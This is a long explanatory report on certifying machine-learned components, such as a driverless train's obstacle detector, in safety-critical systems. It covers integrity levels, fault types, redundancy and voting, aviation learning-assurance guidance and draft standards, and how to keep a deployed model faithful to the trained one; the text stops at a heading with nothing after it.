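# Safety assessment of replicated machine-learned components in safety-critical systems

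## Learned components, their copies, and how safety is assessed

Failure of a safety-critical system, such as an aircraft flight control, railway signal or reactor shutdown system, can injure people or do serious damage. Before such a system enters service, an assessor from a regulator or an independent body examines the evidence that the risk is low enough. Engineers are now adding *learned components* to these systems. A learned component is a model trained from data, usually a neural network, together with the data processing it needs to run. Draft aviation guidance calls this a "machine learning constituent". Learned components are attractive for tasks that nobody has managed to program well by hand, such as detecting an obstacle in a camera image.

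A trained model is essentially a file of numbers, so it is easy to copy, and the exact model that passed the development tests is rarely the one used in service. Engineers rewrite it for the onboard computer, retrain it when new data arrive, run two or three models in parallel, and install the result in a whole fleet. Test results for the original may not hold for the copy, and models run in parallel may not compensate for each other's errors.

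### Hazard, risk and integrity level

Most of the vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety functions that depend on electronics and software. Railways, carmakers and the process industry each have their own version of it. In IEC 61508, harm is injury or damage to people's health, and a hazard is "a potential source of harm". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and safety is freedom from unacceptable risk. A system that is safe in this sense can still have accidents. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, finds this hard to accept. Germany then had more than 5,000 road deaths a year, but its roads were safe by this definition because people went on driving. The definition does give engineers a target. According to the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*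 (2025), they list the hazards, estimate the severity and probability of each, and change the design until the risk falls below a level that society tolerates.

For an obstacle detector on a train, the main hazard is a report of clear track when something is lying on it. Each occasion when there is an obstacle to report is a *demand*. The *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that the detector misses the obstacle on a randomly chosen demand. Multiplying that probability by the number of demands per year gives the expected number of misses per year. *Concepts and Requirements*, a textbook summary from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), sets out this formula.

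An *integrity level* is a standard's grade for the rigour a safety function needs. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SIL), and *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026) gives the figures. A SIL 1 function may fail on between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 demands. Each step up divides both limits by ten, so SIL 4 allows between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. For functions with more than one demand a year, the measure is dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 3 means between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. Chemical plants mostly need only SIL 1 and 2 because they have several separate safety systems, one behind another. Railway signalling needs SIL 4 because it alone sets signals and switches. Cars have a related scale, ASIL A to D, and aircraft have design assurance levels (DAL).

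Those figures apply to hardware that fails at a measurable rate, and they are only part of what an integrity level requires. The requirements for design mistakes are qualitative. NTNU describes an examination of design, production and testing that becomes more detailed as the claimed level rises. It is not obvious which set of requirements suits a learned component, and the answer depends on what sort of fault a learned error is.

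### Random faults, systematic faults and learned errors

A *random hardware fault* affects one device by chance. For example, radiation can flip a bit in one board's memory while an identical board next to it keeps working. Manufacturers can measure and publish the rate of these faults. A *systematic fault* comes from the specification, the design, the data or the training, and every identical copy has it. One of Lundteigen's examples is a level sensor whose range is too short for its job. A new sensor of the same type would have the same fault, so somebody has to change the design.

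Learned errors, like a badly chosen sensor, affect every copy of a system. Once training ends, the parameters are fixed and the model is a function from inputs to outputs. If it reports clear track for a certain image of a grey tarpaulin at dusk, it will do so every time it receives that image, on every computer that holds the same parameters. The error comes from training, perhaps because the training images included too few tarpaulins or an annotator drew a box in the wrong place. The National Academies list both sources of error, along with a tendency of training to favour common cases over rare ones, and conclude that learned perception "will never be perfect". *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021), a survey, likens a biased dataset to an ordinary software bug. It notes that IEC 61508 generally treats software faults as systematic, which would make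 every fault of a learned system systematic too, although the standard is not explicit about machine learning.

Engineers disagree about whether to treat failures of learned components as random. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes giving an AI system part of the budget for random failures, because its behaviour is probabilistic. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper from a largely industrial working group with members from Airbus, Thales and the French railways, calls learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic". *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues instead that measuring software by random failures is infeasible and does not help anyone find the design flaw responsible, and that learned models make both problems worse.

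Much of this dispute is about where chance enters. Training involves chance, and so do the images a train meets on its route, but a finished model's response to a particular image does not, or hardly. A learned error can therefore be systematic and still have a probability of failure on demand, which expresses how often the model meets an input that it gets wrong. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) uses this reasoning to estimate a residual probability for systematic misclassification in trains with no staff on board (GoA 4, a grade of automation). The probability depends on the model's surroundings as well as the model, so it changes when the train moves from a dry line to a snowy one, even if the software stays the same.

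### Four kinds of copying

**Rewriting for the target hardware.** The *trained model* is the version that passes its tests in the training software, and the *deployed model* is the version that runs in service. The trained model usually has to be rewritten for deployment, because the computer on board may be slower, have less memory, or calculate with fewer digits. Delseny and colleagues mention the effects of floating-point arithmetic and the predictability of response times among the concerns. Suppose a detector reports an obstacle whenever its score reaches 0.500, and the trained model gives a fallen branch 0.503. If the deployed model's score is 0.004 lower, it misses the branch. The assessor therefore needs evidence of *semantics preservation*, meaning that the deployed model still meets every requirement the trained model was shown to meet. One way to provide it is to set an *error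 margin*, the largest difference allowed between the two models' outputs, and show that the deployed model stays within it.

**Updating.** New objects keep appearing on an open railway, and the National Academies treat continual retraining as a requirement for any system that works in such surroundings. But retraining can change every parameter, so a successor that has learned to recognise electric scooters may have become worse at recognising fallen branches. To reuse old test results, an assessor needs evidence that the successor still behaves like its predecessor in the situations those tests covered. Situations where it behaves differently, and situations that are new, need fresh tests.

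When models run in parallel, each has its own *channel*, a path that can perform the safety function by itself. *Identical copies* on separate machines work well against random hardware faults, and the assessor checks that the channels are separate. The two channels in Gleirscher and colleagues' design have different cameras, processor boards, power supplies and wiring, and do not communicate with each other. Identical copies offer almost no protection against learned errors, because they give the same wrong answer to the same image. Only *diverse versions* can help with these errors. They are models that do the same job but differ in data, design, training or sensor input. The assessor needs evidence that the two channels fail on different inputs, because a second channel that fails exactly where the first does adds no protection against learned errors. When comparing a deployed model with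 the trained model, however, the assessor wants both to fail on the same inputs, since this shows that the model was copied faithfully.

A *common-cause failure* occurs when a single cause defeats several channels. Torres Echeverria, in a doctoral thesis on the design of industrial safety systems, recommends diversity as the defence but notes that it does not cover mistakes in the specification. If nobody listed tarpaulins among the things a train must stop for, two very different models can pass all their tests and both fail to stop the train for one.

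When one model is installed across a fleet of trains, similarity is easy to establish because every train holds the same parameters. The assessor mainly needs proof that each train runs the assessed version. But a fleet meets far more obstacles than a single train. If a detector misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 and each train meets two obstacles a day, one train would average a miss about every year and four months, while a hundred trains would average one every five days. The misses also would not be scattered like component burnouts, because an object that defeats the model on one train is likely to defeat it on all the others that meet it in similar conditions. For the same reason, a single report can expose the fault for the whole fleet. The evidence has to cover the conditions on every line where the trains run, and the tolerable rate has to hold for the fleet's total as well as for each train.

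### How channels vote

A system with more than one channel needs a rule for combining the channels' answers into one action. In the usual M-out-of-N notation, M is the number of channels that must call for the safe action and N is the number installed. For a train, the safe action is to brake.

One-out-of-two lets either channel stop the train. The system misses an obstacle only if both channels miss it, but a false alarm from either one causes unnecessary braking. Two-out-of-two brakes only when both channels call for it, which reduces false alarms but means the train runs on if either channel misses an obstacle. In two-out-of-three, the majority overrules a single faulty channel, whether it has missed an obstacle or raised a false alarm. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018), a consultancy's guide to industrial shutdown systems, gives illustrative figures for these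 trade-offs.

| Arrangement | Probability of failure on demand | False trips, compared with one device |
|---|---|---|
| One device | 0.033 | 1 |
| One-out-of-two | 0.0014 | 2 times as many |
| Two-out-of-two | 0.066 | about 1/1,500 |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.0043 | about 1/500 |

These figures are for ordinary devices that fail independently. The 0.0014 is about four-thirds of 0.033 squared, the textbook result for two unrelated devices tested on a regular schedule, and includes no allowance for a shared cause of failure. Learned channels may not fail independently, and their false alarms may not be independent either. In *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, Lundteigen and Rausand treat some false alarms separately because they come from outside the device, such as when sunlight reflects into a fire detector. Their formula for these false alarms does not depend on the voting scheme. A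 shadow across the rails that looks like a person could trigger false alarms from two cameras in much the same way.

The most suitable arrangement depends on what counts as a safe state. Torres Echeverria observes that when two channels disagree, the voter cannot easily identify which has failed. A train can stop whenever there is doubt, but an aircraft's safe state is to keep flying to an airport, and an airbag that deploys needlessly can itself cause a crash. Even for trains, false alarms cause delays and reduce people's confidence in the system.

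Gleirscher and colleagues use a voter that reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does. This arrangement is known elsewhere as one-out-of-two, but they call it two-out-of-two because their first number counts the channels that must agree before the voter accepts a result as normal.

### A train with two detectors

Driverless trains have run for decades on closed lines, such as metros with platform doors, where obstacles are rare. The current problem is running them on open lines. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) takes its case study from safe.trAIn, a research project that aims to produce a *safety case* for a driverless regional train. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Many of the train's components rely on AI models.

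The running example is a simplified train whose obstacle detector has two learned channels with one-out-of-two voting. Tests have shown that each channel misses an obstacle on 1 demand in 1,000. This is a generous assumption for cameras, since Gleirscher and colleagues (2023) took 1 in 50 as the best rate that published results would support. The question is how reliable the two channels are together.

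An obstacle detection system can be judged against the human driver or against a tolerable rate of missed obstacles. Tagiew and Balaji (2025) explain in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* that EU rules allow a simplified approval if the computer vision system has functions and interfaces "similar" to those of the driver it replaces. Few measurements of drivers' obstacle detection had been published, so they added 711 of their own, covering reaction time and distance to the obstacle. Gleirscher and colleagues set the tolerable rate for a freight train at 10⁻⁷ per hour, the SIL 3 limit, reasoning that a collision endangers fewer people than it would on a passenger train. They also assume two demands a day.

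The pair fails only when both channels miss the same obstacle:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A misses) = 0.001 × *q*

How much the second channel helps depends on *q*, the chance that it misses an obstacle the first has missed. If both channels hold the same model and receive the same image, *q* is 1 and the pair is no better than one channel. Under *failure independence*, a miss by one channel doesn't make a miss by the other more likely, so *q* is just the second channel's own miss rate, 0.001, and the pair misses one obstacle in a million. If the channels never missed the same obstacle, *q* would be 0 and the pair would miss nothing.

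At two demands a day, one channel alone gives about 8 × 10⁻⁵ misses per hour, more than 800 times the tolerable rate. An independent pair gives 8.3 × 10⁻⁸, which is just within the limit. The pair stays within the limit only while *q*, the fraction of the first channel's misses that the second channel also misses, is at most 0.0012. If *q* is 1 in 100, the rate is eight times too high. Two test reports that each record 1 miss in 1,000 are compatible with every value of *q* from 0 to 1. Gleirscher and colleagues multiply the two channels' probabilities only if a statistical test supports independence, and they would rather build one channel without any AI.

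## How a single learned component is certified

Every calculation about the train's pair of detectors starts from a miss rate of 1 obstacle in 1,000 for each channel. An assessor has to trust that rate before considering how the two channels combine. The most detailed proposals for justifying that trust come from aviation, where a joint committee of regulators, manufacturers and universities has worked on the problem since 2019. Most of the steps would be similar for a train.

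### What conventional software certification relies on

Regulators in the United States, Europe and Canada approve the software in commercial aircraft mainly through a document called DO-178C, as *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) explains. Each piece of software gets a level based on a safety assessment of the aircraft: A if a failure could be catastrophic, B if hazardous, C if major, D if minor, and E if it would not affect safety. Separate standards cover electronic hardware (DO-254) and complete aircraft systems (ARP4754).

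DO-178C requires a development process designed to expose mistakes, but sets no failure rate for software. Developers write down what the software must do, split each requirement into more detailed ones, and write code to satisfy them. At the higher levels, a reviewer can trace any line of code to the requirement that justifies it. Testers derive their tests from the requirements and then measure *structural coverage*, the share of the code that the tests have exercised. At level C the tests must run every statement. Level B adds every outcome of every decision, and level A adds a check that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. A statement that no test has run points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or code that nobody asked for.

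Tests of such code also give the assessor evidence about untested cases. Suppose a program applies the brakes whenever a train exceeds 160 km/h. Tests at 159, 160 and 161 km/h are good evidence of how the program behaves at every other speed, because no line of the code treats 140 km/h differently from 150.

A neural network undermines each of these methods. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), who work for two helicopter makers and the avionics company Collins Aerospace, describe the problems in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Nobody can write a detailed requirement for what a person on the track looks like, so the training images and their labels serve as much of the specification. Traceability also suffers, because a detector may have ten million parameters and a reviewer cannot identify which ones recognise fallen branches.

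Structural coverage is almost meaningless for a neural network, because a single test case can reach 100%. The program that runs the network is mostly a loop that multiplies and adds, and every input passes through all the neurons, so one photograph of empty track runs every statement. Many networks also contain a branch that sets negative values to zero, but one photograph will normally exercise both outcomes thousands of times. An assessor would learn nothing from this coverage about how the detector responds to a child or a cow.

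Testing still works because a finished model gives repeatable answers, but passing a test is weaker evidence about similar cases than it is for conventional software. The detector might find a branch at 200 metres and miss it at 210 in slightly different light, and no line of code shows where the behaviour changes.

Mathematical proof could in principle fill the gap. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes how Katz and colleagues proved exact safety properties of a network for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The problem is NP-complete, so the computation needed can grow very rapidly with the size of the network, and the paper puts the practical limit at a few thousand neurons. Newer tools handle larger networks, but mostly for local questions, such as whether small changes to one image can alter the network's answer, and a proof for one image doesn't cover others.

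### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, calls its replacement *learning assurance*. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, defines this as the planned activities that give adequate confidence that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The component must also reach its specified performance, cope with disturbed inputs, and *generalise*, meaning it does about as well on new inputs as on those its developers used.

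Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left side goes down from broad requirements to detailed design, and the right side goes up through tests against each level of requirement. EASA's diagram for learned components joins two Vs into a W. The first V runs from requirements down through data and training, then up to tests of the trained model. The second runs down through implementation, then up to tests of the deployed model in its system. The aircraft's conventional components go through the ordinary V in parallel. EASA wrote its objectives for aircraft and air traffic control, but the train's obstacle detector illustrates them too.

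The applicant, the company seeking approval, first sets the requirements. Besides the usual ones for safety, function and interfaces, it has to define an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which the component must work. For the detector these might include light, rain, track curvature, speed, and the type and distance of the obstacle, each with a range. One range can depend on another, so the domain might allow 160 km/h in clear weather but only 80 km/h in fog. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of EASA's latest concept paper, the agency treats this domain as a "proxy" for traceability. An assessor who cannot trace an output to a line of code can at least check whether it arose under conditions the applicant declared.

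The applicant also writes requirements for where each data item comes from, who labels it and how, how accurate it is, and how completely the collection covers the domain. Then, during data management, engineers collect, label and clean the images and divide them into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the parameters and the validation set to choose between versions, and they keep the test set aside for the final examination.

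Checking that the data are complete is difficult. EASA suggests, as one method, cutting the domain into boxes and counting the images in each. With six conditions and five ranges for each, the detector's domain has 15,625 boxes, so 100,000 images would average about six per box, and many boxes would be empty. The count also misses whatever the six conditions leave out, such as the colour of a tarpaulin. EASA commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find better methods and published its final report (EASA, 2024). It concluded from this work that completeness needs a case-by-case assessment with several tools and a good deal of expert judgement. This is a weak point in the scheme, because most of the later evidence depends on the data being right.

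Before training starts, the applicant fixes the type of model, the learning algorithm, the performance measures and the acceptable results. The team then trains the model, checks it against the validation set, and adjusts and retrains it until it performs well enough. The finished model is not allowed to keep learning in service.

EASA also asks for a *generalisation bound*, a guaranteed limit on how much worse the model will do in service than in development. The bound is a statement about probability: except with some small chance δ, the gap between the two error rates is less than ε. One classical formula that EASA cites gives

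ε = √[ (*d* · ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *N* ]

where *N* is the number of training examples and *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated a pattern this type of model can fit. Take a very simple model with *d* = 1,000, a million training images and δ = 1%. The gap comes out at 0.087, so a model with no errors in training might still be wrong on nearly 9% of new images. Narrowing the gap to 1 in 1,000 would take about 17 billion images, and a real detector has a far larger *d*. EASA accepts that such bounds are often useless for large networks "without an unreasonable amount of training data".

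A bound on the miss rate is easier to get from the test set, since the calculation does not depend on the model's complexity. If a detector finds every one of *n* independently chosen obstacles, the assessor can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 3/*n*. Supporting a figure of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 obstacles without a miss, or about 4,700 with one miss. A railway could collect that many. But supporting 1 in a million directly would take about three million obstacles without a miss, which is one reason engineers want to reach such figures by combining channels. The test obstacles must also occur in the same proportions as in service, and ten frames from one video count for little more than a single frame because they are not independent.

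During verification, the applicant also uses the test set to check every requirement and to see whether sensor noise changes the answers. Further tests cover snow, fog, conditions outside the declared domain and images altered to fool the model. If the results are poor, the team can go back to the data or the training, but EASA warns that doing so may make the test set unusable. If a team adds images of tarpaulins to the training data because the component failed on them, then runs the same test again, the result partly measures how well the team has adapted to that test. A new test set costs money, so teams have an incentive to keep the old one. EASA expects the test set to share no images with the training and validation sets. Any overlap undermines the 3/*n* calculation, though EASA would consider tolerating some for components of low criticality.

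In place of structural coverage, EASA asks the applicant to measure performance for every pair of conditions in the domain. For the detector, that means 375 combinations, such as heavy rain with a sharp curve, compared with the 15,625 boxes. This is more useful than counting neurons, but it can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as a tarpaulin at dusk on a wet line.

Once the trained model has passed, engineers record an exact description of it, from which they build the deployed model. The description specifies which numbers to multiply and in what order, so a reviewer can trace the code to it, and the conventional standards DO-178C and DO-254 apply again. Applying them can show that the code computes the network correctly, but not that the network detects obstacles well. EASA notes that hardware guidance does not yet address the particular features of graphics processors,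 whose internal timing is hard to predict.

The applicant repeats the performance, stability and robustness tests on the deployed model, using the same test set, and explains any differences from the earlier results. The applicant then integrates the model, first on the target computer and then with the real sensors and neighbouring equipment. The last step is to check the complete system using ordinary system-level methods. Throughout, the applicant must archive the data sets, tools and model versions so that an investigator can reconstruct years later how a model was produced.

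### The draft standard and the European rules

EASA's concept paper is not a rule, and EASA describes it as a first set of objectives rather than "definitive or detailed guidance". Industry expects the detail to come from a standard that the joint committee is writing, numbered ED-324 by the European body EUROCAE and ARP6983 by the American SAE International. The committee's statement of concerns, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), describes the gaps in existing standards and what a new one would need.

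*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the SAE International and EUROCAE committee's slides for a meeting with the US regulator, describes the draft standard. The draft uses the W-shaped process and adds a layer for the learned component between the system standards and the software and hardware standards, without changing any of them. It covers only models that developers train offline on labelled examples (supervised learning), and it leaves out information security and human factors. A developer must first carry out the usual hazard assessment, and cannot use the standard if this puts the function above level C.

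Whether learned errors are random is disputed. According to the same slides, random failure belongs to the hardware, and a deployed model "is software and is either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. Elsewhere, the committee equates safety with meeting agreed performance thresholds. The two statements are consistent only if "correct" means that the model stays within its allowed error rate. On that reading, a detector that misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 can be correct software.

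Publication of ED-324 has been delayed. A ballot that closed in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more from August to mid-September, when the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Reports with supporting information and worked use cases are due six months later, so early users may have to interpret the standard without them. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), which describes a chip design for running networks on aircraft, predicts that regulators will recognise the standard as a means of compliance. A company could then satisfy the rules by following it.

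The delay matters to EASA because the agency is writing the rules at the same time. On 10 November 2025 it published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU's AI Act (EASA, 2026). According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, they cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that learn from data with or without labels. The proposal deals with Levels 1 and 2 of EASA's AI levels, which grade authority and are unrelated to the A-to-E scale. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems work with a person who can always overrule them. The obstacle detector of a train with no staff on board would be closer to Level 3, "advanced automation", which the proposal leaves for later.

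Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. In September, the aviation news site AVweb reported that EASA had not yet responded to them, and that a second proposal would follow, applying the general framework to individual fields of aviation. On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) had also released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, taking comments until 12 August. This issue adds Level 3 AI, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit rules and knowledge). EASA is therefore considering more autonomous systems before the rules for simpler ones are final.

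### The American route and the cruise-level adviser

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants to learn from particular projects before it writes general rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary of the agency's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA intends to use existing certification methods wherever they work, begin with functions of low criticality, and approve only "learned" systems, whose parameters no longer change, not "learning" ones. It settles new questions in an *issue paper*, a document in which the regulator and one applicant agree how that applicant will demonstrate compliance. The contrast with Europe is only partial, since EASA also handles early applications one at a time through special conditions.

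The first notable case was Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which advises pilots on the best altitude. Collins wanted to replace an algorithm that needed a lot of computing with a small neural network, and it and the FAA chose the function as a trial. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is only at level D. Collins submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the training data and procedure, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA then approved an issue paper setting out how this evidence would satisfy the rules, for use with several equipment standards. The issue paper did not ease the requirements on the grounds that the network was only one part of a larger piece of software.

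The case proves that a neural network can get through the existing American process, but it is less clear how much more it proves. DO-178C does not require structural coverage at level D, or a trace from the source code to detailed requirements, so Collins did not have to solve the two problems that are hardest for neural networks. The task was also unusually easy to test. The network replaces an existing algorithm, so engineers could presumably calculate the right answer for as many flight conditions as they liked. No algorithm can do the same for photographs of railway track. In *Certifying the Future*, a trade article from Autonomy Global, a Collins representative says, "We started small." He also argues that assurance does not need reinventing, because engineers verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety whether or not a neural network produces it.

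The FAA has a similar objection to ED-324. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency is concerned that the draft stresses the development process over evaluation of the artifact that will actually fly. It has told industry which properties it expects applicants to specify and then demonstrate, including how closely outputs match the expected ones, the expected error on new inputs and the statistical confidence in that figure, how far outputs shift when inputs change slightly, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. The FAA also wants to know how the model behaves outside its intended conditions.

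Process evidence carries weight for conventional software because decades of flight experience support it. There is no comparable experience showing that a team that follows the W-shaped process will produce a detector with a particular miss rate, whereas a measured miss rate is direct evidence. But measurement depends on process too. If the same annotators overlooked the same grey tarpaulins in the training and test images, the detector will pass, and only a check of the labelling would reveal the mistake. EASA's version of the W-shaped process also requires tests of the deployed model, and the FAA's list includes the completeness of the data, so the two approaches are closer than this argument suggests. The remaining disagreement is about which evidence should count for more when the process was good and the test results are limited, or the other way round.

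### Cars and general industry

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It adapts two older standards for vehicle electronics to AI. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a failed chip or a programming mistake, and ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, such as a camera blinded by low sun. Learned errors don't fit neatly into either category. ISO/PAS 8800 adds a life cycle for data sets, a method for deriving safety requirements for the AI part, and guidance on monitoring after release. It also calls for an explicit argument that the remaining errors are acceptable.

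ISO/IEC TS 22440, on functional safety and AI systems, is intended to supplement IEC 61508 for industry in general. It was still in preparation in spring 2026. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples of application, closed on 11 April.

### The ceiling on criticality

None of the aviation routes yet leads above level C.

| Route | Learned components it accepts | Highest level in aircraft | Highest level in ground systems |
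|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Trained offline; without labelled data, level D only | C | SWAL 3 or AL 4 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 draft | Trained offline with labelled data | C | SWAL 2 or AL 3 |
| FAA issue papers | Parameters fixed before service | D in the Collins case | Case by case |

SWAL and AL are the criticality scales for air traffic control and other ground software, and level 1 is the most critical on both. EASA's 2024 guidance excludes SWAL 2 and AL 3, but the committee's draft standard admits them, so a ground system could fall within the standard and still be too critical for the guidance. EASA says it will revisit its limits as experience accumulates.

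Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes the regulators, could not agree on even initial guidance for levels A and B. Some researchers nevertheless hope to reach level A. According to *DEM* (2024), earlier work had discussed levels D and C, but nobody had reached A. The paper proposes certifying a classifier's individual outputs instead of the whole network, in the hope that this method eventually will. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US project that ran from 2021 to 2024, is more cautious. It recommends new AI-specific standards and run-time assurance, in which a monitor checks the component during operation and a backup can take over. That recommendation goes further than the FAA's preference for existing methods.

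EASA may be relaxing its position. mefby reports that the proposed third issue would let an applicant reduce the required level by one step if the AI demonstrably made operations safer overall. An EASA board would judge each case, and the reduction could never apply to the most catastrophic failures or take the level below a fixed minimum. If the proposal survives consultation, a function that now needs level B could perhaps be approved at level C because of the accidents it prevents. Critics could fairly object that the benefit must also be measured, and that the measurements may miss a rare, severe failure.

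The ceiling would exclude a learned detector that did the train's obstacle detection alone. The tolerable rate of missed obstacles, 10⁻⁷ per hour, is the same as the rate that airliner rules set for hazardous failures, which require level B. The scales of different industries do not correspond exactly, but such a detector would be too critical for either European document. The obvious workaround is to split the job between two learned models, but EASA's 2024 guidance limits this too, because it does not allow a lower level for individual parts inside a learned component.

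## Showing that the deployed model matches the trained one

Test reports usually give the miss rate of the trained model, which runs in training software such as PyTorch or Keras on a large server. Avionics engineers normally have to verify software on the computer that will fly, or justify why results from another computer still hold.

Semantics preservation provides that justification. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) describes it as the main objective of the draft standard ED-324/ARP6983 for this stage of the work. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, calls it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold for the deployed model.

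### Why the two models give different answers

A neural network runs as a long series of multiplications and additions, and the computer rounds after nearly every one. Training software usually stores numbers as 32-bit floating point (FP32), which has 24 bits of precision, or about seven decimal digits. Onboard computers often use 16 bits to save memory and time. FP16 has 11 bits of precision, and BF16, which is FP32 without its last 16 bits, has 8. Integer formats cover the range with evenly spaced values, 65,536 of them for INT16.

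Rounding makes the order of operations matter. In FP32, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 if the computer works from left to right, because the format cannot hold 100,000,001. If the computer subtracts first, it gets 1. A library that rearranges a long sum to suit the processor can therefore change the result.

Compilers can also introduce subtle differences between the deployed model and the trained one. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) built one network for two avionics processors using several compilers. In one build, the outputs no longer matched the trained model's exactly because the compiler had used fused multiply-add, an instruction that multiplies and adds with one rounding instead of two. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 gets 0.01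 if it rounds the product to 5.61 before subtracting. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 0.0088.

Some functions can only be approximated. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), needs an exponential, which software libraries approximate differently. Valot and colleagues found the sigmoid too slow and replaced it with a clamp, which turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. This is a much bigger change than rounding, because at *x* = 0 the sigmoid gives 0.5 and the clamp gives 0. They allow for further training if accuracy suffers. After any retraining, the deployed model has to match the retrained version, because the original is effectively a different model.

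Special-purpose chips are another source of difference between the trained and deployed models. Gauffriau and colleagues point out that designers built machine learning frameworks for easy deployment and high speed, and that the tools may convert some matrix multiplications to integer arithmetic on the fly to suit an accelerator.

Ordinary mistakes can do far more damage than any of this. *TorchLean* (2026), which formalises neural networks in the proof language Lean, draws on studies of real bugs and lists wrong array shapes, mismatched data layouts and padding conventions, and differences in preprocessing. If the training software reads colours as red-green-blue and the camera on the train delivers blue-green-red, an orange jacket will reach the detector as a blue one even if the parameters are perfect. Comparing the two models on a few images would expose that mistake, but a padding mistake,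 which mainly affects the edges of the picture, could go unnoticed over many more.

Copying the parameters without converting them can corrupt every one, because some avionics processors store the bytes of a number in the opposite order to a training server. Valot and colleagues calculate a checksum before converting the file, and the onboard computer verifies it at power-on.

### The model description and ONNX

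Engineers write the onboard software from a *machine learning model description* rather than from the training program. The description sets out the network's structure, operations and trained parameters. In Valot and colleagues' version, it also states how far the deployed model's outputs may differ from the trained model's. It serves as a contract between the people who trained the model and the people who implement it. Where it is vague, the implementation depends on the programmer or the compiler.

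The usual format is ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange). Its specification defines a set of data types, a list of built-in operators such as matrix multiplication, and a way to write a network as a graph. The main training frameworks can export to ONNX, and many tools can read it.

ONNX works well for exchanging models between research groups, but it is awkward for certification. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) note in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that it has no formal semantics, meaning no mathematically precise statement of what each operator computes. In April 2024, for example, a user reported on ONNX's public issue list that the reference implementation of an operator that squares and adds numbers did not match the written specification when one option was set. Two engineers, one following the specification and the other the code, would have built different components, and both could have claimed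 to follow ONNX.

ONNX also records that a number is, say, a 16-bit integer without recording what should happen when a calculation overflows that range. Adding 1 to 32,767, the largest signed 16-bit integer, might give 32,767 or wrap round to −32,768. In a detector, the wrapped value could turn a strong sign of an obstacle into a strong sign of clear track.

The ONNX format also keeps changing. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) counts 18 versions of its operator list by 2023, with 149 additions and 217 updates. An aircraft may fly for thirty years, and Valot and colleagues consider such formats unsuitable for long-term support. They use ONNX to pass the model from data scientists to software engineers, then extract the parameters into plain arrays with a documented layout.

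A working group formed in 2024 to close these gaps with a safety profile, SONNX. According to Jenn (2026), in *SONNX*, the group wants to meet the needs of safety-critical industries without diverging from the ONNX standard. Roy and colleagues report that the group has announced no release date. An offshoot of the project, *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, illustrates the approach. Its developers describe an operator in words, then define it mathematically in a proof tool called Why3. They write a program for the operator, prove that it matches the definition, and extract C code from it. So far they have done this for some operators. Critical Software, a participating engineering company, suggests testing faster code against the verified versions as a trusted reference.

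Valot and colleagues are sceptical, although Valot also co-authored a 2026 paper on SONNX. They object that the machine learning community has not adopted the profile's way of describing models, and that its rigid definitions rule out optimisations for particular hardware. The loss of optimisations is a real difficulty, because a definition loose enough to allow all of them cannot specify the exact output.

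### Four semantic levels

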